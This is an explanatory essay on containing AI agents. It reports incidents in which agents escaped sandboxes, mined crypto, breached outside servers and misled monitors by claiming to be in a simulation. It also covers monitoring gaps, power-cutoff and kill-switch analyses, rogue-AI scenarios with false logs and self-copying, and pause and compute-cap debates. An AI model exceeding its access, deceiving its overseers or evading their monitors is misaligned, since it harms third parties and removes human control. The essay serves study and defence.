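Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) drew wider attention to the case in March. Its headline suggests a deliberate escape, but the researchers describe a side effect of reinforcement learning. Their phrase "the assumed execution boundary" suggests that nobody had confirmed the sandbox was closed. The team responded by sorting the incidents it found in its logs into categories and building new training data and tests for safe behaviour.

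The firewall worked even though nobody expected the agent to misbehave, because its rules weren't specific to AI and applied to all traffic from the training servers. But such alarms react only to traffic that looks suspicious. AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, and most of what they did there would have looked like ordinary browsing or software development.

The table compares how long the main incidents lasted before the organisation running the agent noticed.

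| Incident | Intended restriction | What happened to it | How the operator found out | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | Sandbox | Agent acted outside it | Firewall alerts | Alerts came during training, but the team took several runs to find the cause |
| OpenAI, July | No direct internet access | Agents overcame it | Security alert | 11 days |
| AISI, July | None | Access was deliberate | Traffic alert | 3 days |
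| Anthropic, three incidents from April onwards | No internet access | Open by mistake | Search of old records | Up to 3 months |
| Anthropic, January | No internet access | Open by mistake | Further search of old records | About 7 months |

### Blocking is different from watching

Unlike a block, which works even if nobody understands what the agent is doing, monitoring helps only if someone recognises the danger and then stops the agent. OpenAI's staff handled the first step well in June, tracing the suspicious activity to the right evaluation while investigating a single alert, but they then let the agents continue.

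Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is plausible, because Claude used a connection that was already open and did not deliberately try to escape. Network controls were not enough at OpenAI, where they blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July but the agent found another way out. Because a persistent agent can make thousands of attempts, blocking an attempt is much more useful if it also ends the run and alerts a person, as Anthropic's new classifier does.

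Capping how much data the agents could send out would barely have hindered these attacks, because they sent out so little. Restricting which computers the agents could contact might have stopped them.

### Reading the logs later

Anthropic's logs recorded the January attack, but no one read them until months after the agent had finished, so they did not help contain it. Reading them still allowed Anthropic to warn the victims and to find and fix the misconfiguration before more tests ran. According to The Next Web, a company's legal duty to report an incident starts only when it knows about the incident, so a developer that is slow to search its logs will also be late to report.

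The timing of the attacks suggests roughly how often logs would have to be reviewed. Anthropic's runs each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone who checked the logs every few hours could have cut most of them short. Checks that far apart would have been too slow for the malicious package, which did its damage in about an hour. At OpenAI, agents found the credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and were running commands on its servers the next day. A weekly review would have missed the whole attack, and even a daily one might have come too late.

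### Monitors that were running somewhere else

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of its main reinforcement learning runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the agents got out. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In its security drive that spring, Anthropic had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. All three organisations had removed safeguards from the tests and failed to replace them with close supervision.

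OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in use in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident in detail by then, so the July version might have done worse. The estimate also assumes that somebody would have acted on the alert, which the on-call team did not do in June.

Even a monitor in the right place can miss an attack. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents. The new ones, which block actions live, reliably caught this sort of behaviour. Others, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Monitors therefore need some evidence besides the agent's own account, such as a record of the computers it contacted. More generally, AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are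 getting harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### What the reduced safeguards mean for the evidence

Many of these attacks would probably have failed with the usual safeguards in place. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions in the same evaluation could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. According to Anthropic, the classifiers in its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will attack someone.

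The raw counts are also a poor guide. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found one in 12. But AISI gave every agent an open connection and a hard hacking task, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which access seemed possible. Even at the lower rate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests a year would have several incidents.

The incidents are much better evidence about network restrictions. Testers had removed other safeguards, trusting the sandbox to hold, so the sandbox mattered most under these conditions. The same conditions will apply to anyone who runs a capable open-weight model without safeguards, and to the outside partners who get reduced-safeguard versions for security work.

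Newer models may behave better. In a simulation of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models may have suspected that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how well these figures reflect their behavior on real systems.

Reduced safeguards in hacking tests cannot explain every incident. ROME was learning ordinary skills when it started mining cryptocurrency. OpenAI's problems began on 8 May, when an agent was given a spreadsheet to fill in that required files from the internet. The agent did not have permission to reach them, but it spent a long time trying.

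## Acting after a warning

When the UK AI Security Institute's alarm went off in July, its staff stopped every run within an hour. They could do this because the agents were running on the institute's own machines. Anyone outside the organisation that runs a dangerous system would have much more to do:

1. Detect the behaviour.
2. Identify the system responsible and the organisation running it.
3. Locate the hardware.
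4. Obtain the authority to stop it, or persuade someone who already has that authority.
5. Cut off its access or its power.
6. Confirm that no copy is running elsewhere.

An alarm contains nothing unless people get through these steps in time. Suppose D is the time before anyone notices the danger, A is the time they then need to cut the system off, and C is the time the AI needs to set up a working copy elsewhere. The response can succeed only if

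D + A < C

OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet. If a model were copying itself out over a fast connection, detection that slow would come too late to stop it. If a limit on outgoing data stretched the copying to 12 days, the developer would have one day to respond after detecting it.

### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting off its electricity. The paper treats a power cutoff as the last of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

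| Response | Who would act | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
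| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its systems |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

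The earlier responses could all fail at once. A capable AI could deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that they see no reason to act. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against treating several simultaneous failures as an unlikely coincidence.

In their main scenario, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs and creates new accounts for itself. The original developer cannot switch the agent off because the licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

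A power cut could help here because the agent is dangerous and runs at a known site. In a much worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The scenario's weakest assumption may be that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Enough chips to run a large model are cheap to rent, and this agent has already created accounts under its owner's billing arrangements. If it could copy its weights out, it might rent chips elsewhere before anyone found the original site.

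#### Why an order could fail

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid were not written with a view to urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers were doing to people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order it, but by then the agent could have copied itself.

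The white paper lists five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The agent is hard to locate partly because many more sites could run it than could have trained its underlying model, and the sites that could run it are smaller and less visible.

Backup power is the most concrete problem. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Outages in northern Virginia show how this works:

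- In July 2024 a transmission line failed, and 60 data centres switched to their own generators at once. According to C3 Newsmag's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators*, a standard safety mechanism that protects equipment from voltage changes triggered the switch.
- In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. The data centres it served used backup power for several days, as Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, recounts.

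The first outage also shows that a sudden disconnection can endanger everyone else on the grid. About 1.5 gigawatts of demand disappeared, and grid operators had to deal with a sudden surplus of electricity.

The federal government has an emergency power over data centres' electricity, but its orders free electricity for other customers while the computers keep running. During a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised grid operators to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the Energy Department used the same power during summer heat waves. To stop an AI, officials would also need someone to switch off the generators and batteries, and that person would probably work for the data centre.

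### A government that did stop a model

In June 2026, a US government order stopped public use of two leading models within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. It could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

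The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and it disputed the order, but it obeyed.

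On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned on 1 July.

Most of the steps that would delay cutting the power were already complete. Another company had reported the problem, everyone knew which models were involved, and Anthropic controlled the systems that customers used to reach them. The government could send one letter to one company, which had a business to protect and strong reasons to obey the law. Neither model was acting to prevent its withdrawal.

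The order also required less than containing a rogue AI would. It restricted access but left Anthropic with the weights, so nobody had to prove that no copies remained. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, so the order would have achieved little against such a model.

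The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department also counted remote access to the model as an export, although its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A government can evidently act fast on a doubtful reading of the law if the company complies first and argues later. A utility asked to disconnect a site full of other companies' computers might want a clearer legal basis before complying.

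Acting fast also made mistakes and abuse more likely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was based on neither formal testing nor an agreed threshold for danger. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. The government has since finalised a framework for leading models but has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models it covers.

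### When copies have already spread

Shutting down one company or building is no longer enough once copies of an AI are running around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, assesses three extreme responses. It assumes that the AI threatens human well-being on a catastrophic scale and considers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

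#### Electromagnetic pulse

The United States could detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics below. The strongest effects of each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. The United States would have to space them out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes.

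Even then, many of the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, so the attack could leave people without power while some data centres ran on their generators. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

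#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would try to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- The large networks that form the internet's backbone could withdraw the routes they announce to other networks. This would make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but most of these networks are probably based outside the United States.
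- The operators of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could shut down its root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Governments could physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

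All three would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and much else that depends on the internet. They would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to hunt for those copies without the internet.

#### Using other AI systems

The third response is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. "Hunter/killer" programs would find and delete the AI's copies. Both would have to break into computers and adapt faster than their target, so their makers might lose control of them too. Tighter limits on a hunter would make it safer but perhaps too weak to win. The hunter's main advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

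Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative. The study concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. Vermeer expects narrower measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to be better when the authorities know where particular targets are.

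### Shortening the chain

Governments could reduce some of the delay by making certain decisions before a crisis. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare article on the unpublished framework, proposes in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Congress consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The safeguards would include mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The article describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

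A temporary power suits the problem well because officials could stop a system first and defend the decision in court afterwards. False alarms would still be disruptive. The June order took away models that, by Anthropic's account, served hundreds of millions of people, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable for 19 days.

Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. An official with full legal authority would still have to find the right machines and shut off the backup generators. Governments could require data centres to keep current records of whose systems run on which machines, and to install a switch that cuts both grid and backup power. They could make these requirements a condition of connecting to the grid, but a data centre that generates all its own electricity would escape them. The switch would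 also need strong protection, because a hacker or a hostile state could use it to shut down everyone else's systems in the building.

Rehearsals would show whether such arrangements work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Exercises like this let people practise making the decision. Testing the other steps would require a drill at a working data centre, timing staff as they find a particular customer's system, disconnect it from every network and shut off its backup power.

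Advance agreements with other countries would allow a wider range of responses. Vermeer's three options look so drastic partly because Vermeer assumes that the United States has no time to coordinate with anyone. If governments and network companies had already agreed what each would do, they could work together to isolate particular sites or regions, with far less damage than a global shutdown.

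## The dispute over which approach to rely on

Most people who write about containing AI accept that restrictions and monitoring both have a place, but they disagree about which to rely on and how long either can last. Researchers at MIRI want to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect capable AI to spread anyway and want society to be able to withstand the harm. Others are looking for a way to slow AI development without halting it.

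### Prevention first

Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be much more invasive.

They would also restrict research, because they worry about sudden jumps in algorithms as well as steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could quickly make a compute threshold too lax, and an entirely different kind of AI might need few chips from the start.

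The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment research has years of proven success, experts agree that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse.

A much shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. But the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, and building better ones would add to the danger. People would also need a way to get honest work from a system they could not yet trust. These are good reasons not to count on automated research, but they don't establish that the halt must last for decades. Scher and colleagues themselves say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

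Their plan also leaves the world's AI chips in place so that people can keep using existing models. A country that openly broke the treaty could start a large training run quickly. If governments had destroyed the chips and the factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time because they think strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the treaty, would be enough. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project by other means. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and propose building up to it in stages.

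### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor set out a rival view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents, and they warn that drastic interventions could make things worse. Their main defence is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

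The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* develops the case against restriction. Nuclear controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the same comparison and finds that compute is the closest equivalent to these materials but easier to obtain. The basic methods for building AI are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only months, governments should use that time to prepare.

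A government that wanted more time would need to restrict open-weight models, and then perhaps paid access to private ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They are especially wary of measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies that did not commit it, and bypass normal lawmaking. The June order that took two Anthropic models offline arguably did all three.

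Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. When the internet let malicious programs spread around the world, governments did not ban computers. Software companies improved their products and paid outsiders to report flaws. Automated tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders use them too. For biological attacks, they would screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials.

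Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may get powerful AI before hospitals and power companies have repaired their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They recall that teenagers once brought down major websites, and they expect poorly defended organisations to be at real risk again. They think restricting access may help for a while but would leave society badly exposed if a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train.

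The weakest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is that governments have neglected it too. Resilience requires money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the US government is not known for being good at this. It would be unfair to compare the potential of resilience with the actual record of restrictions.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different dangers in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss people who misuse AI, who still need materials, skill and time. Scher and colleagues fear a system that outthinks everyone and acts for itself. Better patching might achieve little against such a system, but someone who considers it unlikely has much less reason to accept a halt.

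The two sides now disagree less about the value of gaining time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They still expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they call resilience the most neglected defence. Koonin reaches a similar conclusion in a paper for the Hoover Institution, arguing that states will struggle to verify limits and will not want to give up the benefits of AI.

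### Building the brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself on this subject. His argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) starts from the fact that safety research takes time. If humanity can survive some realistic cases only by slowing down, anyone who rules out slowing down has no plan for those cases. He therefore wants to "build the brakes" so that governments can slow development if the evidence of danger grows. This is easier to defend than a halt, because people can support having brakes without agreeing on when to use them.

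Carlsmith considers the practical difficulties serious. Governments can use the concentrated chip supply as leverage, but research into algorithms is much harder to monitor, and each improvement makes any hidden chips more useful. A simple halt is easier to arrange than a system that approves each new step. To approve a new model, an international body would probably need to see its algorithms, which participating countries might not want to share. But if some developers began evading the halt, governments would soon need a way to decide which projects could safely continue.

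Measures to slow AI development could also do harm. Carlsmith worries mainly that they would concentrate power and that careful countries would lose ground to authoritarian ones. A badly run attempt might also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

Scher and colleagues answer the first worry by pointing to the alternative, in which one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That comparison matters only if someone manages to align it, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do so. The argument is therefore weaker for readers who share their pessimism.

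On the second worry, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the research, adding chips becomes more like adding researchers. Parrack considers three ways slowing down could go wrong: China might pool its compute when American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The smuggling and rental figures make failing export controls the most immediate concern, and the United States would have more reason to care whether those controls work if it slowed its own companies.

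By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined the debate. He called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to control how fast the most capable models improve, but described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause on AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

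### Capping the compute used for research

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and warns that politicians may otherwise grab a flawed version in a hurry. The most concrete answer comes from Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their proposal combines monitoring with a limit on one use of compute:

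1. Each company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on which type of chip.
2. The company converts the different chips into a common unit. AI tools and human staff then decide which jobs count as capability research. A job counts if it helps to make AI more capable in any way, even if it also helps safety.
3. The company publishes the share of compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks.
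4. An independent auditor checks the figures.
5. The company keeps capability research below an agreed share and moves the remaining compute to customers, safeguards and other research.

Larsen and Dean give an example of how a company's compute might shift.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research, including customer data reused for training | 66% | 20% |
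| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would gain in the short run, so the proposal may attract more support than a ban. The proposal would also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need compute for experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only the large training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding improvements that went unused, and AI could advance suddenly when training resumed. Rivals could also steal the improvements in the meantime.

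#### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) by a year. They call the estimate rough and say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. Governments would have to use that year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

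A year is at least plausible. If a company's total compute grew about fivefold a year, as compute for the largest training runs does, cutting the research share from 66% to 15% would leave its researchers with as much compute as they had about 11 months earlier. This calculation ignores the work of human researchers and any acceleration from AI, so it is only a check on the size of the effect.

#### An error of about 6%

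The proposal depends on honest accounts. In the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive. The figure is an estimate, since no company has tried this.

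If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a 15% cap could allow a true share of 21%, giving the researchers 40% more compute than the rules allowed. The cap would still be useful, but the delay in the calculation above would shrink from 11 months to about eight and a half.

Two of Dean and Larsen's biggest worries are that a company might use outside compute that its records do not cover, or classify capability research as something else. Either could happen without anyone deliberately lying. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither, and to describe about 30 supposedly harmless projects chosen at random. They also want false reports to carry legal penalties, which would give boards and executives a reason to check their staff.

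The line between safety and capability research will probably cause the most trouble, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a way around this in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. An auditor could more easily check whether work had been published than why a researcher did it, and a company would gain little from passing off capability research as safety work if it had to publish the results. But this version is much stricter, because it leaves only 5% of compute for everything else.

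#### Where the compute should go

An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) raises doubts about giving so much compute to customers. Gan asks whether additional compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the main example, taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

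If that is right, the amount of safety research matters more than the size of the cut in capability research, and Larsen and Dean would misallocate most of the freed compute. But the result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. Someone who doubts that safety research can succeed quickly would value the delay itself more.

Other proposals use similar tools under different conditions. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would shift resources only after automated AI research passed a set level of risk, so the benefits of faster progress would continue until then. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for internal research, and rejects six-month training pauses as a poor tool on their own.

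In December 2026 the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which from April 2027 would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research. The bill would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate their own research. The AI Futures Project supports the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

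### Whether monitoring can work in principle

All these proposals depend on being able to monitor an AI system reliably. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

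The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that always gives a correct answer to the question "Will this program harm people if it runs on this input?"
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a second program that runs T on that input, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The second program causes harm only if T stops. If T runs forever, the harmful part never begins.
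4. The checker's answer about the second program therefore reveals whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that a program that tries to solve the halting problem must give a wrong answer, or no answer, in some cases, but can be right in others.

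A monitor can label each action "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and block every action not labelled safe. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this solution because it requires the controller to allow all harmless actions, but a developer may be willing to block some of them.

Engineers can prove the safety of only restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change could never be restricted in this way. A monitor that required a proof of safety would block nearly everything such a system was meant to do, as Bostrom's perfectly sealed box would.

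In practice, a monitor does not have to predict everything a program will ever do. In the proof's example, it could let T run indefinitely and block the harmful act if the program ever reached it. A time limit also removes the halting problem, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

The remaining problem is recognising harm. The proof's second program contains a clearly labelled harmful instruction, whereas a real agent might divide an attack into steps that each look innocent. Experiments are needed to measure how often a monitor misses such attacks. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, but still describes successful human confinement of a powerful AI as unlikely.

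Developers already use weaker versions of the rule that a monitor should block any activity it cannot confirm is safe, although this interrupts work. OpenAI, for example, requires staff to pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out a severe alert.

A compute threshold applies the same rule on a larger scale. Nobody can tell in advance which large training runs would produce a dangerous model, so MIRI's treaty would forbid them all, including many harmless ones. The halting problem is therefore no reason to prefer restrictions to monitoring. Either approach can be made safer by blocking more, but it would then also block more harmless activity.

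### Why limits and monitoring need each other

Lifland points out that a company, like a country under a treaty, could evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on hidden chips, even if the limit isn't about compute. To enforce a delay before a company uses a new model for its own research, someone has to know what all its chips are running. If every agent must have a monitor, someone has to check that the company hasn't switched off the monitors in another building.

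The cost of monitoring may determine how long a limit agreed between countries lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival powers that agree to pause AI development. The agreement can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement holds until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The dates depend on the assumptions, but cheaper monitoring would prolong a pause even if the limit stayed the same.

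A more ambitious arrangement would combine detection with enforcement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which each country holds a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their work by withholding it, so a country that saw a violation could stop it without having to persuade the violator. This would require chips far more secure than today's, and it would also let each government shut down its rivals' data centres over an unrelated quarrel.

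Monitoring also depends on limits on hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for verification partly on the grounds that compute is measurable and few companies have enough of it. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large sites, but not every office with a computer.

Without restrictions on research, that advantage would soon disappear. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

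Training caps and auditors can do little once the weights of a dangerous model are public, so Scher and colleagues want governments to stop anyone from building one. Kapoor and Narayanan expect highly capable models to become public anyway, so they would focus on making hospitals, laboratories and power grids harder to attack.
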